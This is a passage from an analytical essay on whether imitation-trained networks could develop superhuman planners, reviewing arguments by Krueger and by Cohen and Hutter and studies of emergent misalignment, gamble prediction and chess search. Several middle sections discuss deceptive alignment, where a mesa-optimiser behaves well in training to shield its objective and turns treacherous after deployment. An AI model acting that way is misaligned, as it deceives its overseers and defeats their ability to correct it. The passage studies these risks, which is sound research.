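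A network's window could be longer or shorter than this. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the loss, so by the time a network can plan, it has probably learned many simpler facts, including how often the receptionist just cancels. Suppose it already gives a simple cancellation a probability of 0.96, and then develops a planner that gives it 0.03. If the network averaged the two predictions, the probability would fall to 0.495, and the loss on each simple cancellation would rise from 0.06 bits to about 1 bit. Training would soon stop the network from using the planner for cancellations, but would keep it for arranging the week's appointments, where the planner predicts her well. So even if the ability to plan appears suddenly, it need not control everything the network does.

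This is less reassuring about situations where the network has no old habit to rely on, such as the practice's first computer failure. But if the record never includes a computer failure, the finished network has the same problem. So the window adds a risk only when the record contains the relevant evidence and the network hasn't learned from it yet.

### The first agent inside the network

Another commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* gave a reason why the dangerous period might never end. The commenter argued that the network would start as a jumble of heuristics but would eventually need something more like an agent to imitate people well. The first such agent would be only somewhat accurate. Further training could make its values and heuristics more human, or it could make the agent smarter and more rational, and so better at working out what a human would do and copying it. The commenter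 thought the second more likely, and expected the result to be something like a person with more alien values.

Cohen replied that he didn't think the methods of 2019 produced mesa-optimisers, though he agreed that they could if developers scaled them up. He also mentioned a formal result about a learner that always uses its single most probable hypothesis. If the truth has a positive prior probability, then for any margin of error there is some amount of data after which the learner's predictions stay within that margin, even for events far in the future. The learner could still be a dangerous planner for a time, because the result allows any behaviour before that point. Cohen added that real training uses heuristics to find a model and doesn't compare all the possible ones.

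Cohen then wondered how a treacherous agent could survive training. At each step it would choose between blending in and turning on its makers, and he expected every update to push it towards blending in. The commenter answered that an agent which already blended in would get smarter with each update but keep its values, because it would act on its guess about what training rewarded. Cohen accepted that this was possible, but thought the agent would have to be very careful and would find it hard to preserve any inclination to eventually turn treacherous.

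The commenter's story is weakest at the stage before the agent blends in. Suppose an early agent in the network wants a full diary and predicts that the receptionist will invent a penalty. Training could correct this error by adding a limit to the agent's planning, which would improve the next prediction. It could also lead the agent to understand that it is in training and should hide its preferences, but that improves nothing until the agent has several new beliefs and acts on them together. An algorithm that proceeds by small improvements should usually find the limit first. The story is easier to believe if the agent's goal is accurate prediction, because anything that makes such an agent smarter helps it predict. But that agent is the attention director from Yudkowsky's argument, and it has little to gain from power.

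A different comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* linked the window to the amount of data. Optimisation is a fairly simple concept, so a learner could pick it up from a few records of people solving a puzzle, while a full description of human values needs far more data. A hypothesis that fits a small record is therefore likely to be an optimiser with goals that aren't human. The commenter imagined trainers who value authentic experiences but never get a chance to show it. Their imitator would fill the universe with people in virtual-reality pods who don't know that their lives are fake.

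More data would narrow this gap, except for values that nobody in the record had reason to express. But an imitator with a mistaken value would fill the universe with pods only if it had also failed to learn the limits on how much people will do to get what they want. Even a small record of the receptionist's work contains plenty of evidence about those limits.

### What a half-trained planner could do

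Nobody acts on a model's predictions during behaviour cloning, so a capable planner that appears partway through training is dangerous mainly if people use the model before training ends. Cohen was optimistic about weeding out mesa-optimisers with a penalty on resources, but set a similar condition: "as long as we only ever see the final product of the optimization".

Developers can easily break that condition. They save copies of a model throughout training, and they might test one of these copies with tools, or release an early version while a better one is still in training. An imitator that keeps learning while it does its job has no final version. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator is of this kind, and it depends on asking the human for help when it knows least.

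Training may also end somewhere other than a local minimum, which is a setting of the parameters that no small change improves. Cohen was reassured by the fact that gradient descent finds local minima, because he expected a network at such a point to be a pure predictor if there was even a slight penalty for wasted resources. Wei Dai asked what would happen if future techniques could do better than finding local minima. A more immediate problem is that developers usually stop training large language models while the loss is still falling, so the models they release are not at a minimum.

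If nobody uses the half-trained copies, a planner can do harm only by persisting into the finished model, which might require it to influence its own training. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way this could happen, which they call deceptive alignment: a mesa-optimiser performs well during training so that training doesn't change its objective, then pursues that objective after deployment. Its objective has to extend beyond the next parameter update, or it would gain nothing by waiting.

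Cohen and Hutter construct a version of this argument for imitators and reject it. They point out that the original examples concern agents trained by reward, and that the paper claims only that deceptive alignment could happen. Their first objection is that the agent may not have the beliefs it would need to deceive its trainers. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs in training change its parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the world. But, like the attention director, it can treat its environment as ending when the current prediction is complete. It also doesn't need a view about which part of the world it is, and current planning algorithms seem to manage without one.

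Base models learn from text how developers train neural networks, so some of these beliefs may be easier to acquire than Cohen and Hutter suggest. But knowing how training works in general gives a planner no reason to apply that knowledge to its own choices, and it doesn't need to do so to predict the receptionist's next reply.

Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that even a well-informed agent couldn't protect its parameters. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that computes what the human would do, the "subimitator". During training, the agent's only important job is to let the subimitator run and approve its answer. That job requires no computation, so a simplicity bias should replace the agent with a constant. Even without such a bias, the network would predict better if training repurposed the agent's parameters for something useful, such as spotting exceptions. An agent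 that can only choose whether to approve an answer has far too few options to cancel out the pressure on all of its parameters at once.

This is persuasive when the agent and the subimitator are separate. In Krueger's argument, though, the planner *is* the model of the human. The network uses it to predict which slot the receptionist will offer, so training tends to keep it, but also to correct it whenever it looks further ahead than she does. This kind of planner can survive training without deceiving anyone, but the longer it survives, the more of her limits it should acquire, at least where the record shows them.

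### The order in which networks learn

Experiments can partly test Krueger's contrast between networks and Bayesian predictors. Mingard and colleagues treated an untrained network as a prior, in which the probability of a function is how often random parameters produce it. They studied functions with seven yes-or-no inputs, of which there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38). They could weaken the network's bias towards simple functions by changing how widely the initial parameters varied. By combining the prior with a measure of how well functions fit the data, they accurately predicted which functions networks learned by gradient descent.

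That favours Cohen, because it suggests that small networks end up roughly where a Bayesian learner with the same prior would. But the comparison covers only the end points, and Krueger was concerned about what happens during training.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) examines how what networks learn changes during training. Belrose and colleagues made artificial data that matched the simplest statistics of the training data, such as averages and correlations between pairs of values, but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks did well on these data early in training and then lost the ability. They also found evidence of this progression in language models, where the simplest statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences.

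These results support Krueger's argument in one way, because they show that a network can pass through a stage when it treats unfamiliar inputs quite differently from how the finished network does. But they also suggest that networks learn the simplest things first, and planning isn't one of them. Knowing that receptionists usually cancel appointments without a fuss, for example, takes little more than knowing which words tend to follow which. A network that learned in this order would know a great deal about how people ordinarily behave before it could plan anything.

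Memorisation can also come before insight, the reverse of the order Krueger described. In what is called grokking, small networks trained on arithmetic problems first memorise all the training examples and only much later find the general rule. If planning developed like that, the network would already have memorised many examples of human limits by the time it learned to plan. But these networks are tiny and see the same few examples many times, so they are weak evidence about how a large language model would learn to plan.

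### General and narrow solutions in fine-tuning

Some of the most relevant evidence on large models comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small dataset. In 2025 Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced cleaner examples of it with new datasets, including one of bad medical advice. Their fine-tuned models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter, a small addition that can push a layer's output in only one direction, was enough to cause it. They also found an abrupt change in the adapter during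 training that corresponded to an abrupt change in behaviour. This is the closest result here to Krueger's "aha" moment, although the model acquired a broad tendency to give harmful answers, not an ability to plan.

The broad tendency seems much the same in different models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-1 adapters on just nine layers. From one fine-tuned model, they extracted a direction in its internal activity associated with misaligned answers. Removing this direction also suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on other datasets. Six of the nine adapters contributed to misalignment in general, while two specialised in the subject of the training data.

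The same researchers then asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. They found that it can, if training includes a KL penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned a general solution that changed those answers too. The general solution reached a lower loss for the same size of change to the model and was more robust to perturbations.

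The local claim is that an imitator plans like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few. A preference for general solutions supports Cohen and Hutter against this claim. If it is easier for a network to change its behaviour everywhere than in one place, this split should be hard to learn. But the same preference would allow a simple rule to spread too far. A network that learned from chess engines to pursue a goal without limit might also do so when scheduling appointments.

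In ordinary imitation, the rest of the record prevents this. The fine-tuning data covered only medicine, so no example contradicted the general solution. An imitator of people trains on chess games and phone calls together, and each phone call counts against predicting a ruthless receptionist, much as the KL penalty counted against bad answers on other subjects. The rule could still spread to situations that the record doesn't cover.

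Training does not always favor general solutions. When Betley and co-authors trained models to write insecure code only if a trigger appeared in the prompt, the models were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats this kind of confinement as a basic feature of the effect. So networks can learn to behave well in one context and badly in another if the data provide a clear cue. Chess notation would be an excellent cue, which makes the local claim somewhat more plausible than Cohen and Hutter's word "cumbersome" suggests.

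There are also doubts about how robust the findings are. Like earlier studies, *Semantic Containment* uses another model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, object that the rates such studies report depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, using 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, so the "general solution" may be several solutions.

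It is also probably general only relative to what the model already knows. Text is full of villains who give bad advice and have bad intentions, so a model can change its behaviour everywhere by drawing on a character it can already simulate. The small size of the adapters fits this explanation. Superhuman planning is different, because no author has written down how it would go, and a small adapter is very unlikely to supply the missing skill. So these studies are better evidence about how goals and attitudes spread than about how planning ability spreads.

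*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which bears on whether bad behaviour is temporary, also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning. At first, a small number of good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of the length of the responses in the data. Once the lengths were evened out and the meaning preserved, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect, so the abrupt change that Turner and colleagues reported is a doubtful basis for an alarm. To find out whether a training run had passed through a dangerous stage, a developer would do better to test copies saved during training, in a setting where they could do no harm, than to infer it from the finished model's behaviour.

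## Whether trained predictors expect people to be more rational than they are

If optimal planning is the simpler hypothesis, as Krueger presumed, a system that predicts people imperfectly should tend to expect them to choose better than they do. Gambles are a convenient test because anyone can calculate which gamble pays more on average, and psychologists have recorded what people choose in thousands of cases.

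### Predicting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambling machines. It used the 9,831 problems in which participants saw the probabilities and got feedback. At least 15 people answered each problem, and each person chose five times.

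Suppose one machine pays $27 for certain, while another pays $25 with probability 0.9 and $92 with probability 0.1. The second machine's expected value is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70. Someone who always maximised expected value would choose the second machine, but many people prefer the certain $27.

In the main task, the models predicted which machine a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. Liu and colleagues measured how well the predictions correlated with people's real choices and with the rule "take the machine with the higher expected value".

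| Model | Immediate answer: real choices | Immediate answer: expected value | With reasoning: real choices | With reasoning: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | not tested | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The models predicted overly rational choices only when they reasoned in writing first. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the expected-value rule. Every model's predictions had a higher correlation with the rule with reasoning, and no model's did without it. Reasoning also brought the predictions somewhat closer to people's choices, at least as measured by correlation. This makes sense because expected value influences people, but the models relied on it too heavily.

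Part of the tilt toward rationality could come from asking for a single answer. If 60% of people chose the better machine in every problem, a predictor that understood people perfectly would always guess the better machine, and would look like a perfect maximiser. Liu and colleagues partly dealt with this by also asking what percentage of people would choose each machine. The tilt remained when GPT-4o could express uncertainty in this way. After reasoning, its percentages typically differed from the expected-value rule by about 26 percentage points and from the real percentages by about 36. The real percentages differed from the rule by about 51.

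A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which nearly describes an expected-value maximiser. When they asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices instead, the predictions it made after reasoning correlated less with expected value (0.87) than its predictions for people did. They correlated more with real human choices (0.63, against 0.53 to 0.55 for men and women of various ages). GPT-4o could evidently represent a less rational chooser, but didn't do so when predicting people.

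Models don't always err towards expected value when they predict people's gambles, either. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini predicted participants' lottery choices from details such as their age and income. o1-mini was more accurate, but both models predicted more cautious choices than participants made. Treating people as expected-value maximisers would be a different mistake, because such a maximiser is indifferent to risk.

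### Inferring what people want

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem of inferring someone's preferences from their choices. They adapted an experiment in which participants saw 47 decisions by another person and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. For example, someone who takes a bag containing one black candy over a bag with four candies of other colours probably likes black candies a lot, but taking the only bag on offer reveals nothing about a person's preferences.

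A rational observer would assume that people usually choose the bag worth most to them, and would use Bayes' rule to infer from their choices how much they value each candy. The original participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the rational observer's. GPT-4o, after reasoning, produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' and 0.95 with the rational ones. When the items were electric shocks, people's rankings matched the rational ones less closely, and GPT-4o's were closer to people's (0.87) than to the rational ones (0.74 at most).

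So people also treat others as more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people expect others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they are themselves. But they didn't ask anyone to predict people's choices between the gambles in choices13k, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o predicted those choices worse than an ordinary person would.

Models can also draw irrational conclusions from choices. In one study in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models were told that people had chosen 28 units of one currency over 26 of another. ChatGPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred the first currency, although the larger number alone could explain the choice.

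### Models making their own choices

In a related paper, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models make their own choices. They gave three standard psychological tasks to five models and 360 people. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, and the two decks with the biggest immediate rewards lose money in the long run. All five models found the better decks more reliably than people did. Fitting a learning model to the choices suggested that the language models relied more on accumulated past results and chose more consistently than people.

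The results were less uniform in the Cambridge Gambling Task, where players bet on whether a coin is under a red box or a blue one. Unlike people, the models nearly always picked the more common colour. But people raised their bets as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet under 30% and finished with a lower score than people. So "near-optimal" describes most of the scores but not all of the models' behaviour.

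These experiments provide little evidence about imitation, because Li and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the participants and did not ask them to act like people. A good score at the task therefore doesn't mean that a model failed to predict people. A model might play the Iowa task almost perfectly and also accurately predict the mistakes people make in it.

Studies of newer models have mixed results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but that advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a more expensive one. Describing the purchase as a treat or as otherwise pleasurable, rather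 than as practical, more than doubled the average model's chance of choosing the expensive product. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account also affected the choice, which is hard to justify if the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way.

Neither greater size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably removed these effects. But the models weren't simply copying people. According to the psychological theory that Sun and colleagues used, such cues should make buyers care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue changed in both ways. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives no sign of a general move to a standard economic model. It found that one Gemma model's preferences among gambles fitted neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from expected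 utility theory.

### Training on real choices

If the bias toward rationality comes from a prior, enough data on real choices should remove it, just as the cancelled appointments ruled out the optimal planner. A predictor that expects people to choose the better machine 95% of the time, when they actually choose it 65% of the time, would lose a 200-bit prior advantage after about 320 choices, and the choices13k dataset contains nearly a million.

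In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small assistant model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 90% of the problems in choices13k and tested it on the rest. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the recorded percentages, a variant in which only the human data count towards the loss, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning to an accurate percentage.

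All three methods left a typical error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 36 for GPT-4o in Liu and colleagues' test, though the comparison is rough because the problems differed. Zhu and colleagues did not report how much of the remaining error came from predicting overly rational choices. But the average bias in that direction can't be larger than the typical error, so most of a bias as large as GPT-4o's must have been removed. Some of the 12 points must be noise, since as few as 15 people answered each problem.

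The model trained with reinforcement learning still reasoned step by step, calculating expected values and then adjusting for things like people's dislike of risk and of losses. Written reasoning therefore need not make predictions too rational, provided that training rewards accuracy about people. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an expected-value maximiser, the model soon learned to compare expected values, though risk aversion still occasionally appeared in its reasoning.

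Psychological theory can also reduce the error. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier neural network called Mixture of Theories, which combines several ways in which people might value money and perceive probabilities. Its typical error was about 11 points, slightly lower than that of the trained language models, while a neural version of prospect theory alone had an error of about 14. So for this kind of choice, an accurate predictor can be a fairly compact description of how people depart from expected value.

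The most ambitious system of this kind is Centaur, which Binz and co-authors described in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on transcripts from many psychology experiments, counting only the human responses towards the loss. This is essentially behaviour cloning on experimental participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur also predicted people better on tasks that were not in its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. What it learned about people therefore carried over to some new situations, although these were still psychology experiments.

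Critics accept that systems like Centaur predict behaviour well but doubt that they explain much. Zhu and colleagues say such models offer little insight into how people think. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues more generally that a good fit to behaviour does not identify the process behind it, because the same choices between gambles might come from risk aversion, selective attention, rules of thumb or a mixture of these.

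That criticism matters for Krueger's argument as well as for psychology. Low error on new gambles is good evidence that data correct a predictor's tilt toward expecting rationality in the kinds of situations the data cover, but it can't establish that the predictor has learned the human limits that would matter in other situations.

### Three explanations for the tilt

Apart from the wording of their question, Liu and colleagues' result has at least three possible explanations. A simplicity prior might favour expected value because it is a short rule. The training text might describe people as more reasonable than they are. Or later training, which rewards helpful answers and correct reasoning, might have pushed the models away from what they first learned about people.

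The simplicity explanation doesn't easily explain the immediate answers, which followed expected value less closely than people do. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 psychological theories to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. In the best fit, the model mostly treated probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them and gave every outcome equal weight. Ignoring probabilities is simpler than calculating expected value, so a preference for simple rules can make a predictor expect people to choose worse than they do. Krueger's presumption about the direction of the error therefore doesn't follow from simplicity alone.

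The explanation from text fits the candy experiment well, since a model that learned from human writing would pick up people's habit of treating others as rational. Liu and colleagues also point out that editing removes mistakes from books and articles. A passage that poses a choice between two gambles and then reasons step by step is probably a textbook exercise, which usually ends by choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. A base model that continued the passage that way would be imitating the textbook's author correctly, even if a real person offered the gambles would choose differently.

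The training data can also make a model more human-like. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), a language model was trained on artificial arithmetic examples. Its internal representations best predicted human choices when the probabilities and amounts in those examples were about as common as they are in real life. It seems a system can resemble people partly because it was trained on the sorts of numbers people encounter.

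Comparing base models with their further-trained versions is the best way to isolate the effect of later training. If a model overestimates people's rationality because of a simplicity prior or biased text, the base model should already do so, whereas an overestimate caused by later training should appear only after that training.

Binz and colleagues made this comparison by measuring the log loss on each human response in Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Base models predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. Training to follow instructions worsened the fit by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training for reasoning worsened it by 0.14. These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as newer base models predicted people better.

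That favours the explanation from later training. It also counts against the idea that more capable imitators move towards an inhuman ideal, because the newer base models were closer to people. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites human biases, which is plausible, since reasoning tasks were among those with the largest gaps. But log loss doesn't show the direction of an error, and they did not measure whether the further-trained models expected people to be too rational.

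Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, come closer to measuring this. They compared 120 base models with further-trained versions of the same models. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money, the base model predicted people's behaviour better in 213 of 235 comparisons. People in these games retaliate, return favours and remember how the other player has treated them. The further-trained models seem to have predicted behaviour that human raters would approve of.

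In games with only one round the result was reversed, and the further-trained model made the better predictions in 57 of 71 comparisons. It also did better in 62 of 90 comparisons on simple lotteries, the closest match to Liu and colleagues' gambles. All these predictions came straight from the models' probabilities, without written reasoning. So later training does not worsen every prediction about gambles, and may well improve those made without written reasoning.

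Shapira and colleagues also compared predictions for the one-round games with the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.28 for base models' predictions and 0.41 for those of further-trained models, so later training moved predictions towards the equilibrium. The correlation for people's own choices was higher, at 0.62. By this measure, both kinds of model predicted that people would be less like ideal players than they were, though noisy predictions would also lower the correlation.

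Some weaker evidence comes from how models play games themselves. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationality Check!* that three fine-tuned relatives of Llama-13b played closer to equilibrium than Llama-13b did. Most of the models they tested still played less rationally than people.

Later training combined with written reasoning therefore seems to explain the results better than a simplicity prior does. The wording of the question and the habits of human writers probably contribute too. The evidence is still indirect. A better test, which none of these studies fully carried out, would give the same gambles to base models and their further-trained versions, with and without reasoning. It would also leave out the remark about maximising dollars and measure how far each prediction erred towards the better gamble.

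### How far gambles are from power

Even a large and stable bias toward predicting rational choices would be very far from power-seeking. Someone who always picks the better of two gambling machines is choosing optimally, but only between two options and over a single step. Predicting this involves no long-term goal, no desire for control and no action outside the experiment. GPT-4o overestimated how reliably people do arithmetic.

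An imitator of the dental receptionist with the same flaw would choose the tidier of two appointment slots a little too often. To cause the kind of harm Krueger had in mind, it would also have to look much further ahead than she does and consider actions she would never take, such as lying to the practice's owner. Experiments with gambles can't test for either, because the experimenter supplies all the options and each choice ends when the machine pays out. Chess and navigation are somewhat closer to Krueger's concern, since both require people to plan several steps ahead, and people often stop planning too soon.

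## Whether planning helps an imitator predict human behaviour

Krueger's argument starts from the claim that a good imitator will recover a planning process. Researchers have tested this in mazes, household tasks and board games by adding planning to an imitator and checking whether it predicts its demonstrators better. How much planning gives the best predictions is also evidence about how people plan. If people are close to optimal planners, more planning should keep improving the predictions, but if they plan in a limited way, too much planning should make the predictions worse.

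### Assuming that the demonstrator wants something

Syed and Schapire (2012), in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, describe a method they first presented in 2007. Their learner looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + α V(π)

The sum measures how well π fits the recorded actions. V(π) is the total reward that π would earn on average, and α sets the strength of the assumption that the demonstrator seeks reward. In Bayesian terms, a policy's prior weight grows exponentially with V(π).

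The experiment used simulated mazes of 30 by 30 squares, with a large reward in the far corner and penalties on 15% of the squares. The demonstrator knew where the penalties were and took the best route. The learner knew only about the reward, so some of the demonstrator's detours seemed pointless to it. Even so, assuming that the demonstrator wanted the reward made the learner more accurate on average over 50 mazes. The assumption helped for values of α across a thousandfold range.

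An older method assumed that the demonstrator acted optimally according to the learner's own map. For some settings this worked better when there were few examples, but the assumption soon hurt performance as examples accumulated. The mazes had many good routes, and the method favoured particular ones too strongly.

Syed and Schapire also made the demonstrator worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. Their prior still helped when the demonstrator earned about 80% of the best possible reward. This supports a modest version of Krueger's first step, since it shows that treating a demonstrator as having a goal can be useful even when its behaviour is well short of optimal. But the demonstrators were programs with random faults, and the researchers supplied the reward. The finished policy was a list of action probabilities for each square and time step. The learner used planning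 to compute that list, but the imitator did no planning when it acted, so it was agentic only in that its behaviour looked goal-directed.

### Search that stays close to human moves

Chess is a better test because websites have recorded billions of moves by real people, along with the players' ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the Maia models, neural networks trained to predict individual human moves. Each model is trained on players in a narrow range of ratings and chooses moves without searching ahead. Success is usually measured by move-matching accuracy, which is how often the model's most likely move is the one the person played. Nobody expects this to reach 100%, because people can choose different moves in the same position.

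Maia predicted people better than ordinary chess engines did, and adding search with an engine's usual settings made it worse. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that a gentler kind of search helped. Their program follows 50 lines of play from the current position. Along each line it favours moves that have led to good results so far and moves that the imitator considers likely. At the end of the line it estimates who is winning, and it uses that estimate to update its opinion of every move on the way. The result is roughly the policy π that maximises

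Σ Q(s,a) π(a|s) − λ D(τ ‖ π)

where Q(s,a) is the estimated result of playing move a, τ is the imitator's policy and D is the KL divergence. A large λ keeps the search close to the imitator, and a small one lets it pursue good results.

| Players predicted | Imitator alone | With the best λ tested | With the smallest λ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
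| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little planning improved the predictions, and improved them more for stronger players, who presumably plan more. Too much planning made the predictions worse for players of every strength. We would expect this if people are limited planners, and it supports Cohen and Hutter.

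Many settings made the program both better at predicting people's moves and much stronger, and some of these won over 90% of their games against the imitator alone. Both could improve together because the imitator had been too weak. The Maia model for players rated about 1900 played hundreds of points below them. An imitator that has to choose a move in one pass through a network may be unable to calculate as far ahead as a strong player does. These imitators planned worse than their demonstrators, which is the opposite of what Krueger worried about.

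In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained the chess model Allie on 91 million online games to predict each player's moves, thinking time and resignations. They also trained it to estimate who would win, again using only human games. In one version, Allie searched ahead for longer in positions where it expected a person to think for longer. Search raised its accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit appeared for players rated about 2300 and above.

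The effect on strength was much larger. Zhang and colleagues put several versions of Allie online, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them and the older Maia models. Against opponents rated about 2500, which is grandmaster level, Allie performed at 2136 without search and at 2528 when it searched more on moves where it predicted a human would think longer. With the same average amount of search spread evenly over all moves, it performed at 2318. So Allie matched expert strength more closely when its planning roughly followed human habits than when it planned equally on every move.

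Improving the network can improve predictions more than adding search does, at least for most players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which scored 57.1% on the test that Allie had used, with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters and no search. One reason for its success is that its input includes the previous seven positions as well as the current one. People form plans and tend to follow them, so their recent moves help to predict the next one. A network can learn such regularities without comparing the consequences of different moves.

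Search still seems to improve predictions of the very best players' moves. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, took the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate them. A small network then learned how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% for fast games by players rated over 3000. Some of that gain could have come from the extra training, so Carlson also compared smaller versions that differed only in whether they used the engine's evaluations. The evaluations cut the log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

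This result could easily arise if the top players were secretly using engines. Carlson excluded accounts that belonged to bots or that the website had flagged for breaking its rules, but may have missed some cheats. The results for Go make this explanation less likely. Search reduced the loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15, before Go programs surpassed professionals, and by a similar 2.2% for games from 2025. It made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

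Planning doesn't improve predictions in every game. Jacob and colleagues also studied Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which success depends on both cooperation and conflict. Search that stayed close to the imitator scored about 1.4 times as high as the imitator but predicted people no more accurately, and search that ignored the imitator predicted people much less accurately. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of people's orders.

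All the systems that search are agentic in the sense that they contain a planning computation. They are good evidence that planning can help predict experts, which makes Krueger's first step more plausible. But because their designers wrote the search by hand and chose how much influence it should have, these systems aren't evidence about whether training would produce a planner by itself.

### Short scripts instead of goals

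Much of everyday life requires less calculation than chess. Someone waiting at a pedestrian crossing is probably following a routine, and we can predict when they will walk without knowing where they want to go. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor called ROTE that is built on this idea. ROTE gives a language model a record of someone's behaviour, and the model writes many short Python programs that might explain it. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit the record.

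Each program predicts one action at a time, and ROTE allows for a small probability ε that the person does something else. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action gets a probability of 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.02. If one program predicts 18 of 20 actions correctly and another predicts 15, the likelihood of the data is about 91,000 times higher under the better program. Under a simplicity prior, this would offset about 16 bits of extra program length.

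The main test used a grid in which a player walks around and moves coloured blocks. Ten participants acted out ten routines, such as patrolling the grid or collecting blocks of one colour. ROTE predicted their next actions more accurately than a behaviour-cloning network, a language model prompted for the next action directly, and a method that inferred the person's beliefs and goals and then worked out what such a person would do. Across all the experiments, ROTE's advantage was as large as 50%. It also predicted the participants' actions about as well as 25 other people did.

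Short scripts beat a method that assumes planning, which looks like evidence against Krueger's first step. But the participants had been told to act out a routine, which clearly favours a predictor that looks for routines. Human predictors were still much better than ROTE at some tasks, including the goal-directed task of moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A script can also contain a small planner. The programs that defined some of the original routines used a standard algorithm to find the shortest path.

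Jha and colleagues asked the language model for short, efficient code and told it to assume that behaviour followed simple rules, so they didn't test whether a simplicity prior alone would favour scripts over planners. Their results do make it more plausible that the shortest good account of a person combines routines for most situations with planning for a few. An imitator that learned "walk up until something blocks the way, then walk down" would look purposeful without containing a planner. If it learned the routine incorrectly, it would have no goal to pursue too thoroughly.

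Most of the dental receptionist's work is probably routine. She has a usual way to cancel an appointment and a usual order for gloves, and only the weekly diary needs much planning.

### An imitator that cannot see the clock

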